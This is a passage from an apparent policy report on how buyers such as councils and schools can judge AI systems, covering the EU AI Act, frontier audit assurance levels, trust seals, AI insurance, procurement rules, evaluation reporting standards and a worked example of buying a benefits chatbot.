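The Act's high-risk category includes AI in products already covered by European safety law, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. A chatbot that assesses whether a resident qualifies for a benefit is probably high-risk, but one that only explains the benefit rules probably isn't. The Act doesn't bind British councils, but a provider that sells in both Britain and the EU may well use the same documents for both.

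Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, the metrics used and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it works for particular groups of people. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number, so the provider can choose a flattering metric. The disclosure duty would still improve on current practice in the American public sector, where more than half of the provider disclosures that Kuehnert and colleagues examined contained no performance results.

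Deployers must also follow the instructions, oversee the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and make sure that any input data they control is suitable. They must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies, and banks that use AI for credit scoring, must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, including who could be harmed and how. To do this well, they will need exposure and loss estimates like those for the benefits chatbot.

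For most uses on the list, the provider's own staff check the product and its documents against the Act, and the provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. A notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, takes part in the assessment of some biometric systems and of products whose own safety law requires one, including many medical devices. A hospital that buys AI software for reading scans can therefore often rely on an outside assessment, but a city buying a benefits system will usually have only the seller's.

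The EU AI Act leaves much of what counts as meeting its requirements to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of these standards, so a certificate for it doesn't create that presumption.

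The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025, and the bodies then aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, a deployer that wants the accuracy information that Article 13 requires will usually have to ask for it.

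### Assurance levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. At higher levels, auditors have more access, spend more time on the audit and accept fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can't exclude | Estimated cost |
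|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a model and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; some access to the model's internals, logs, incident records and staff | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
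| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

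Only AAL-1 was achievable when the proposal came out in January. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. They called the cost estimates very uncertain.

An assurance level describes how certain auditors are of their conclusions, not how safe the company is. Auditors could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, though published conclusions will tend to be favourable because companies can fix problems before publication. A buyer should therefore read the conclusion before the level. "AAL-2" on a sales page, without the auditors' findings, would show only that the audit was fairly thorough.

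The levels also have little relevance to most purchases by councils and schools. They apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and to risks such as cyberattacks and stolen models, although they also cover errors that harm users. A small firm that sells a benefits chatbot is unlikely to pay for even the lowest level. At a failure rate of 2.0%, the chatbot gains the council £192,000 a year, which is less than the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost.

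### Common Criteria

Buyers of computer security products can misread such a scale. Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating these products, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). At EAL1, evaluators test whether the product's security functions work as described. At EAL7, the developer must also supply a formal, mathematical verification of the design. The levels rank the depth of the evaluation, while a separate document, the security target, lists what the product is supposed to protect against.

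Buyers and sellers often treated a higher level as a sign of a more secure product. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, which was high for a commercial operating system. But the certificate's requirements assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and covered only casual or accidental attempts to breach security. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that the evaluation gave buyers good reason to believe Windows met these requirements, but that the requirements were inadequate. Then, in August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP.

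A product certified at EAL2 against determined attackers could have suited a bank better than one certified at EAL4 against careless colleagues. The American scheme later stopped relying on the levels and began to evaluate products against detailed requirements for each type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones. This made it easier to compare two firewalls, but it took years of work on each type. There are no comparable requirements for AI benefits chatbots or homework assistants.

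### The argument for relying on certificates

Few deployers could repeat an auditor's work, so it is reasonable for them to rely on a certificate if these five premises hold:

1. The certifier knows more about the product than the buyer does.
2. The standard covers the risks that matter to the buyer.
3. The certifier can afford to refuse a certificate.
4. The certificate remains valid evidence after the provider updates the model.
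5. The buyer understands what the certificate covers.

Website trust seals offer some of the best evidence on these premises. In the 2000s many American websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

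A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site)

In Edelman's data, these probabilities were about 0.17% and 0.38%, so visitors should have trusted a site less if it showed the seal. The pattern held after Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites complex enough to have forms or downloads.

TRUSTe seems to have had less information about sites than SiteAdvisor's software did. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and on complaints from users. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything. AI auditors at AAL-1 are in a similar position because they accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. A government body may not have guaranteed access either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's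 AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute did not regain access for 17 days.

TRUSTe's defenders could fairly reply that Edelman tested the sites for things the seal never covered. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and its rules neither limited how much email a site could send nor banned bundled adware. But this doesn't justify a visitor's reliance on the seal, because junk mail and spyware were among the risks visitors cared about.

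The Cyber Essentials standard is better matched to the risk it addresses. DSIT cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's protections dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, compared with none when the protections were absent. Certified organisations also made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC, the government's cyber security centre, later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate.

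The claims data can't show how much of the difference the certificate caused. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, and the certificate has no effect. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of uncertified ones are, the claim rates are 1.4% and 4.6%, which is 70% fewer claims among certified firms. DSIT notes that users of the scheme may have been more security-minded to begin with. If certified firms got the policy free and the others chose to buy it, the buyers may also have been firms that expected to need it. The figures mostly describe small organisations, since the free cover is only for those with a turnover under £20 million and pays out at most £25,000, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*.

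Whether certification makes firms more careful matters less to a buyer choosing between suppliers than to the government. If careful firms are more likely to get certified, the certificate helps a buyer find them, even if it didn't make them careful. With TRUSTe, less careful firms were more likely to get certified. Cyber Essentials could also become less informative if large customers keep demanding it, because careless firms will then get certified as well. Already, 35% of the users surveyed said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it.

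A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it certifies has a reason not to refuse them. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, and Edelman found a report of only two revocations in its first ten years. TRUSTe (2006) objected that 12% of applicants failed, and that every successful one had to change something first. This suggests that the process was more than a formality, but it doesn't show that the sites that passed were better than the ones that never applied. Edelman also found that the share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members grew from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (These figures use each site's later behaviour as a stand-in for how it behaved at the time.)

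Credit ratings provide a cleaner test of whether the payer affects the assessment. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did until 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers and the difference disappeared. Ratings paid for by issuers can be badly wrong. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

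Stricter certifiers exist but may struggle to grow. BBBOnLine, a rival of TRUSTe, evaluated applicants in detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's data (1.0%) were untrustworthy. The Wilson interval for that rate, 0.4% to 3.0%, includes the 2.5% rate for uncertified sites, so BBBOnLine's sites may have been no more trustworthy than those. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals, had a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

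Changing how auditors are paid may work better. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a trial with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Some plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. Others got a randomly assigned auditor who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and their plants polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so the payment alone may not explain the result. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to move away from payment by the audited company before the industry grows much further.

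Updates are a bigger problem for AI than for websites or bonds. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose the benefits chatbot's provider switches to a cheaper model and the failure rate rises from 2.0% to 4.0%. The council would go from gaining £16,000 a month to losing £48,000 a month, but the provider's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would remain valid because the way it manages AI hasn't changed. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", and the provider is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

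Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change. They acknowledge that experts don't yet agree on which changes should affect a certificate. If every small update cancelled it, providers might delay useful fixes. Common Criteria had this problem. Each certificate covered one version of a product, so a customer who installed a security patch was no longer using the certified version.

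There is less evidence on whether buyers understand a certificate's scope, but experiments on labels suggest that people assume labels cover more than they do. Official bodies also read too much into certification. A Cyber Essentials leaflet from the NCSC puts the 92% drop in insurance claims under the heading "92% More resilient", although a firm can make fewer claims without being any better at recovering from an attack. The UK government treated the same figure as proof that the scheme works in a speech on its tenth anniversary.

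Buyers also act on certificates. In DSIT's survey, 61% of the scheme's users were more likely to choose a certified supplier, and 48% spent less time checking certified suppliers. Relying on a certificate is sensible for basic computer security, where the standard is narrow and fits the risk. A council that skipped its own test of a chatbot because the provider had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would save a few days of work but have no evidence about the chatbot's answers.

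### Insurance as a price for risk

An insurer has a stronger reason than most certifiers to judge a product correctly, because it has to pay claims when it is wrong. The certifier TRUSTe, for example, told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates. An insurer's premium has to cover expected claims, running costs, and a margin for uncertainty, so a deployer might read a low premium as an expert's opinion that the system is safe.

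The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines certification with insurance. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors check the provider's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak private data, invent facts or misuse its tools. The company requires new tests at least every three months, which partly addresses the problem of updates. But testing whether attackers can make an agent misbehave doesn't show whether it gives residents the right advice about benefits.

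Other insurers have been trying to avoid these risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can refuse to pay for certain injuries or losses caused by an AI system, even if the customer's general liability policy would otherwise cover them. Several insurers have also asked American regulators to approve exclusions of their own. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle such requests quickly and to require explicit AI cover from the advanced AI companies they buy from. (Two of their co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.)

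Even a policy written for AI may not cover the losses a deployer expects. Armilla, which sells AI insurance through the Lloyd's market, has offered policies that pay when a system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Suppose the council bought such a policy for a chatbot with an assessed failure rate of 2.0%. The policy might pay if the rate rose to 6%, but it would not cover the 800 serious errors a month that the council expects at 2.0%.

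A premium also reflects only the losses that turn into claims. At a failure rate of 2.0%, the chatbot costs residents £56,000 a month. Most affected residents would never find out they had missed a payment, and few of those who did would sue. If 2% of the residents' losses led to successful claims, the insurer would expect to pay £1,120 a month. A monthly premium of £2,000 would then be enough for the insurer, but a councillor who took it as a measure of harm would greatly underestimate residents' losses.

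Insurers also have very little data. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false advice, against Air Canada in 2024, cost the airline about 800 Canadian dollars, which is a poor guide to how large or frequent future claims will be. Suppose an insurer has covered 200 AI systems for a year without a claim. By the rule of three, the chance of a claim could still be as high as 1.5% a year. If an average claim costs £500,000, the insurer's expected cost per policy is anywhere from almost nothing to £7,500 a year, and it must set a price within that range largely by judgement.

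More customers would help only slowly. Under a standard actuarial rule, an insurer can be 90% confident that its observed claim frequency is within 5% of the true one after

(1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

By the time AI insurers have that many claims, the systems behind the early ones will be long out of date. The rule also assumes that claims are independent, but a fault in one popular model could produce claims from hundreds of customers at once.

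Cyber insurance has existed for much longer than AI insurance, and it still influences security less than its supporters hoped. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, finds that insurers influence their customers' security but that market realities may weaken this effect. For now, an AI insurer's questions and exclusions are probably more useful to a deployer than its price. For example, if an insurer will cover a council's chatbot only when officers check its answers about eligibility, the council learns that the insurer is worried about errors in those answers.

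### Assurance policy in Britain and America

British policy has concentrated on the people and firms that check AI systems. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. It valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024 and projected that it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. That forecast measures how much assurance firms might earn, and their earnings could grow without buyers getting safer systems.

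techUK's *One year on* (2026) lists the roadmap's four actions: bringing together a consortium to professionalise the market, writing a skills framework, working out what information assurance firms need from developers, and launching an innovation fund. The consortium started work only this year. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported its launch in June, and BCS, the professional body for computing that leads it, gives it an initial term of one year. In September the skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics were still in progress, and the field had no professional body to uphold standards.

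The fund has also been slow to open. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million fund for research, prototypes and pilots of new assurance methods. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, expected applications to open in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise as it opened. Progress on measurement has been more concrete. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the police's face-search software, now runs a Centre for AI Measurement to develop common metrics. The government website marks the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Labour government, so the roadmap may no longer reflect current policy.

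UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for organisations that certify others to ISO/IEC 42001. This would help buyers avoid incompetent certifiers. But UKAS would check the certifier, and the certifier would check how the provider manages AI. Neither would measure the chatbot's failure rate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a scheme that looks more closely at the product, in which the AI Security Institute would help set requirements for firms that evaluate models in critical services, and UKAS would certify the firms that meet them.

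In the United States, state and federal lawmakers, the White House and AI companies have all proposed outside assessments this year. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys these proposals and warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. The news site Transformer reported that by early December Congress had three major proposals for regulating advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none is law. They concern the most advanced models, so a school buying a homework assistant from a small firm would still need evidence about the assistant itself.

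A White House executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme. It directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that the scheme is neither a licence nor a condition for selling a model. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) predicts that banks and other regulated companies may treat the assessments as a seal of inspection anyway, but doesn't report any bank that has done so.

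The administration had not published the metrics or said which results it would disclose when it finalised the plans in August. If banks come to treat participation as approval, they will be relying on a test of how well a model can carry out cyber tasks. A high score could mean that the model is more useful to attackers, and banks could not learn from a low score whether the model gives customers correct information about their mortgages.

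## Disclosure documents and procurement standards

A certificate gives buyers someone else's conclusion. The alternative is to give them the evidence in a standard format, with a procedure for using it, although this means they have more to read.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a website that collects published test results for AI models and displays them in one format. Each score has a path with up to five levels:

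| Level | What it identifies | A GPT-5 score | The benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH | Benefits advice |
| Composite | A collection that includes the benchmark, if there is one | Artificial Analysis | None |
| Benchmark | A set of questions with a scoring method | MATH-500 | The officers' 600 questions |
| Split | One part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics | Eligibility |
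| Metric | The rule that turns answers into a score | Accuracy | Share of answers seriously wrong |

Someone who reads only that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH can't tell that the figure covers one part of one version of the test. For the chatbot, following the full path leads to the 7.3% failure rate on eligibility instead of the overall rate of 2.0%.

The site adds four signals to the scores:

- Reproducibility is whether the report includes the settings that someone would need to rerun the test. For most tests these are the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum length of an answer.
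- Completeness is how much of a 28-item description of the benchmark is available, including its intended uses and known limitations.
- Provenance is who reported the score (the model's developer or an outsider) and which risks the benchmark relates to.
- Comparability is whether scores for the same model on the same test differ by more than 5% of the scale, either between organisations or between test settings.

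The site's research view lists the missing settings by name. The default view, meant for policy staff and other non-technical readers, instead has a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented," along with short notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The site doesn't give grades or pass marks.

Reuel and colleagues used the format to audit about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the entries, each a combination of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility setting. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested a model on the same benchmark, developers reported none of these settings and outsiders reported an average of 16.6%. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of its description filled in. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had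 reported a result. In 51.9% of the groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

The last figure describes 94 of only 181 groups, in a collection of almost 50,000 model-benchmark pairs, so it doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable. Among all pairs with scores reported by more than one party, 7.2% diverged. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a benchmark with 30 questions, two more or two fewer correct answers on a second run change the score by 6.7 points.

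Some of the disagreements between scores may not be real. The software that matches names across sources identified the right benchmark in only 77.4% of a sample, so the site may sometimes compare scores from different tests. It may also compare results from different models. The site lists scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on one benchmark, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

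The 98.2% figure is more useful to a deployer because it means a buyer who wants a second opinion on a score will rarely find one on the site. One may exist elsewhere, since the collection doesn't include every published result.

Nobody has yet shown that the cards help buyers. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people found through their own networks. Most tested models or worked in policy, and none was a procurement officer. The feedback was generally positive, and the policy head of a non-profit called the time saved "huge", but systematic usability tests have yet to be done. The cards describe models, whereas the council is buying a product with its own instructions and document search. Readers must also judge for themselves whether a score is good enough for a given use. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, although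 a fully documented benchmark can still contain the wrong questions.

### From results to a conclusion

A complete record of a test doesn't explain why somebody decided that the system was safe enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that covers this decision for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out and explain how the actual results led to their conclusion about the risk. They should also report what evidence would have proved that conclusion wrong, whether they committed to those conditions in advance, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

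The AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes and offices, has broader guidance. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators report a test's purpose, the uses it is relevant to, the method, the exact system and settings, any conflict of interest, and confidence intervals for almost all results.

The AAIMES guidance helps readers draw their own conclusions, while STREAM makes developers explain theirs. A deployer with no statistician probably needs the explanation more. Following STREAM's approach, the chatbot's provider might write:

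> We think the chatbot is suitable for general enquiries because it gave a seriously wrong answer to 1 of 450 general questions. We would have dropped this claim if it had given 5 such answers, because the 95% interval would then have included your 2.5% threshold. One of our two benefits advisers disagreed with the claim, because none of the questions mentioned a second job.

The adviser's objection may be the most useful part, because the council can ask for more questions about second jobs. STREAM and the AAIMES guidance cover how evaluators report a test, so a thorough report can still describe a poor test.

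### How public buyers request evidence

The GovAI Coalition, a group led by American public agencies, has a fact sheet on which providers describe their product and its performance. The coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024) helps agencies choose and interpret the metrics. It includes a table of "good" ranges, such as 85–100% for accuracy, and warns that these depend on the use. The council should not rely on them, because at 85% accuracy the chatbot would give 6,000 wrong answers a month. It would meet the council's 2.5% threshold only if at most one in six of those answers was seriously wrong, and the medicines helpline's 0.5% threshold only if at most one in thirty was.

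The coalition's suggestions for particular uses are better. For a tool that drafts memos, agencies can measure how long staff spend correcting the drafts. For a camera that counts hikers for safety, mistaking a deer for a hiker matters much less than missing a hiker. These measures describe the work itself, so a manager can judge them without knowing statistics.

Many of the disclosures that Kuehnert and colleagues examined included no performance results, so a buyer needs both a disclosure form and a rule for handling answers left blank.

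IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a procedure for public bodies buying AI systems, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. Starting with the problem could lead a council to ask whether it needs a chatbot before it compares products. But a council could follow the procedure and still accept a meaningless accuracy figure.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises public buyers to ask about known failure modes and to include procedures in the contract for handling incidents and returning to an earlier version. For small purchases, it suggests focusing on security documents, guaranteed uptime and costs. A school that used this shorter list to evaluate a homework assistant would not learn how often the assistant gives wrong answers.

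American federal agencies have more bargaining power than a school, and their rules cover testing in more detail. The main rules on buying AI are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from OMB, the White House budget office. They apply to invitations to bid issued after 1 October 2025, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* reports that providers must give agencies the access and time to complete an independent evaluation, and must disclose their testing methods and results. Under a companion memo on "high-impact" uses, agencies are to pause or stop using systems that don't meet its minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review.

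A third memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers language models and implements an executive order that requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report outputs that violate these principles, and a model, system or data card. They can also request bias tests and benchmark scores, but an agency that requests only the minimum will see test results only if the card contains them.

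OMB acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller may get less information, because what it gets depends on the original developer's cooperation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the memo for letting providers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

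The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, has proposed a contract clause with stronger testing rights. It released a first draft in March, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In June, it published a revised draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August.

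Under the June draft, the government could run automated assessments of a model at any time and suspend its use until the contractor fixed any problems, according to PRIA's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations*. In return, contractors would be protected by an exception for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before the government ends a contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

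### The legal case for continuing evaluation

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that American agencies already have the legal authority to keep testing AI after they buy it. General procurement rules let them inspect and test purchases and make contractors keep evidence of quality. Other laws require agencies to measure the results of their programmes.

Buyers can easily sign such rights away. A law school with experts in AI governance almost accepted a licence that banned any "test or review" of an AI product. The provider dropped the ban after last-minute negotiations, which suggests it may have been standard wording that other customers could have had removed too. Ho and colleagues want lawmakers to consider making such bans unenforceable in public contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. In the meantime, a council loses almost nothing by refusing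 such a ban.

Agencies don't always use their authority to evaluate AI. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that affect people's rights in 2024, but its 2025 evaluation plan includes none of them. The department also reported beating every performance target for a system that picks out travellers and cargo for inspection, but the targets covered things such as uptime and the value of drugs seized, not accuracy or false alarms. The rules written specifically for AI also rest on executive orders and memos, which a later administration can withdraw.

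### A one-page request for the benefits chatbot

A council can make a similar request without a federal agency's legal department. Suppose it sends the chatbot's provider a single page with seven questions and gets these invented answers:

| Question | Provider's answer | What the council does |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did you test? | Version 3.2, in May, with its document search switched on | Confirms that this is the version on sale |
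| How closely did the test match our work? | Benefits officers wrote 600 clear questions; none came from residents | Plans a trial with real enquiries |
| How many failures were there, and how bad were they? | 12 serious and 30 minor; 11 of the serious ones concerned eligibility | Has officers check answers about eligibility |
| How uncertain are the results? | 1.2% to 3.5% serious errors overall, and 4.1% to 12.7% for eligibility; officers read all 600 answers | Compares both ranges with its 2.5% threshold |
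| What have you not tested? | Appeals, follow-up questions and languages other than English | Sends these enquiries to an officer |
| Can we run a local trial? | Yes, for eight weeks before the full contract starts, and you may share the results | Runs the trial and shares the results with other councils |
| What will you tell us about changes? | We will give 30 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions or the search | Retests before accepting the change |

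The council treats a blank or vague answer as "not tested". The provider doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, and most of the answers should already be in its test records. If they aren't, the provider may have tested too little or kept poor records.

In the first part of the trial, officers check every answer before the resident sees it, so that residents don't act on errors the officers catch. If the failure rate stays at 2.0%, the council needs to check about 3,800 answers to get the whole 95% interval below its threshold. At £1 an answer, the checks would cost £3,800, about as much as the chatbot is expected to gain in a week. They would take one officer 190 hours, or about three days a week for eight weeks.

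An error rate doesn't show whether residents are better off with the chatbot. To find out, the council could randomly send half of its general online enquiries to the chatbot and half to officers, then compare how many people ask again and how many miss a payment.

A randomised trial in Colorado shows why the comparison group matters. Ho and colleagues describe how staff who administer benefits tried a generative AI tool for establishing the facts of a case. The staff liked it, and the results looked good against historical figures, but the trial did not find the expected time savings over the control group. Anyone who had compared the tool only with past performance might have credited it with an improvement that would have happened anyway. The tool may have made decisions more consistent across reviewers, which a satisfaction survey could have missed. This was a single trial of a tool for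 staff, so it isn't evidence that a chatbot for residents would fail to save time.

The contract should also specify what happens after an update. Suppose the council tests each new version on 600 fresh questions and rejects it if officers find 20 or more serious errors. A chatbot whose failure rate was still 2.0% would fail this test by bad luck about one time in 50, while one whose rate had risen to 4.0% would fail about four times in five. But a chatbot at 3.0%, which would lose the council £16,000 a month, would fail only about one time in three, so the council should also keep sampling live answers.

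The council should also keep its questions private, because the AAIMES Network warns that developers may train later models on published questions. The council could reserve the right to end the contract if the provider changes the model without notice, refuses a retest, or can't produce a passing version within, say, 60 days.

### Who does the extra work

The main objection to disclosure is that it moves work from people who understand the system to people who don't. A provider can reply to a request with 150 pages that mention an important limitation in one sentence, and later argue that it warned the buyer. If a sales document cites ten benchmarks and each comes with a 28-item description, the buyer has 280 items to read. Even the US Treasury, with over 100,000 staff, has fewer than five people who evaluate programmes full-time, according to Ho and colleagues. A village school has none.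 In Crisan and colleagues' study, non-experts needed guidance to understand even a short model card.

Reuel and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that scores without context leave interpretation to the people least able to do it. Both complaints are reasonable, since a buyer has to guess what a bare score means and has to search a 150-page document for the sentence that matters.

Layered documents put a short summary above the details, as the default view of an Evaluation Card does. But somebody has to decide which caveat is the main one, and a mistake affects everyone who reads only the summary. The cards take their benchmark descriptions from another project, which writes them with a language model and checks them for accuracy but not for important omissions. A description can therefore be correct and still omit the limitation a council most needs to know. The one-page request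 reduces this problem because the buyer chooses the questions.

Sharing tests across a sector reduces total work. Many benefit rules are the same for every council in a country, so councils could share one test for those rules. If the test cost £20,000 to write and mark, 50 councils could each pay £400, then spend about £200 more checking answers about their local rules. A flaw in the shared test would mislead all 50, which is a good reason to keep a small local trial.

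The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a small unit inside GSA, is a precedent for a central team. It completed more than 120 evaluations with American agencies from 2015 onwards. It no longer exists, so such a team may need funding that doesn't depend on one government. Ho and colleagues suggest an independent non-profit for AI, modelled on MDRC, which foundations and federal agencies set up in the 1970s to run trials of social programmes.

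A deployer can also pay a consultant or an assurance firm to read the documents. At a failure rate of 4.0%, the chatbot would cost the council £48,000 a month, so a £5,000 review is worth buying if it has much more than a one-in-ten chance of preventing one such month. The same calculation wouldn't justify a review for a school with a free quiz generator. The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors suggests that the reviewer should work for the buyer, not the provider.

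For small deployers, shared testing is probably the best of these options. With a summary, they still have to judge whether the test fits their work, and few can afford a consultant. The council could reasonably use all three for a large contract.

### Who answers for a mistranslation

Suppose an evaluator tests a chatbot on 600 questions, none of them about disability benefits, and reports that it gave 12 seriously wrong answers. A reseller shortens this to "98% accurate on benefits". A council then launches the chatbot for all enquiries, and a resident loses £200 after it gives a wrong answer about a disability benefit.

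The council should compensate the resident, who had no part in the purchase and can't be expected to trace the mistake through three organisations. A ruling similarly required Air Canada to pay for its chatbot's false advice. The council should then be able to recover the money from the reseller, which removed the warning about the limitation on disability benefits. If the reseller had passed on the warning and the council had launched anyway, the council should bear the loss. The evaluator would be at fault only if its report was wrong or hid the limitation.

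The council can attach the provider's one-page answers to the contract as binding statements. Similarly, OMB tells federal agencies to make the relevant disclosure requirements a condition of payment. This condition helps agencies end a contract if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

The company that made the mistake may have no contract with the buyer. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that GSA's draft clause addresses this by extending its duties to the whole supply chain, including developers that never signed the main contract. A council can't impose terms on a large AI developer, but it can require its own supplier to get the information or write "unknown".

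Binding answers could make providers more cautious about giving any numbers, as California's fines may do for AI developers' safety promises. The council's rule for blank answers counteracts this, because a provider that won't say how often the chatbot is wrong about eligibility can sell it to the council only for questions about opening hours, at a much lower price.
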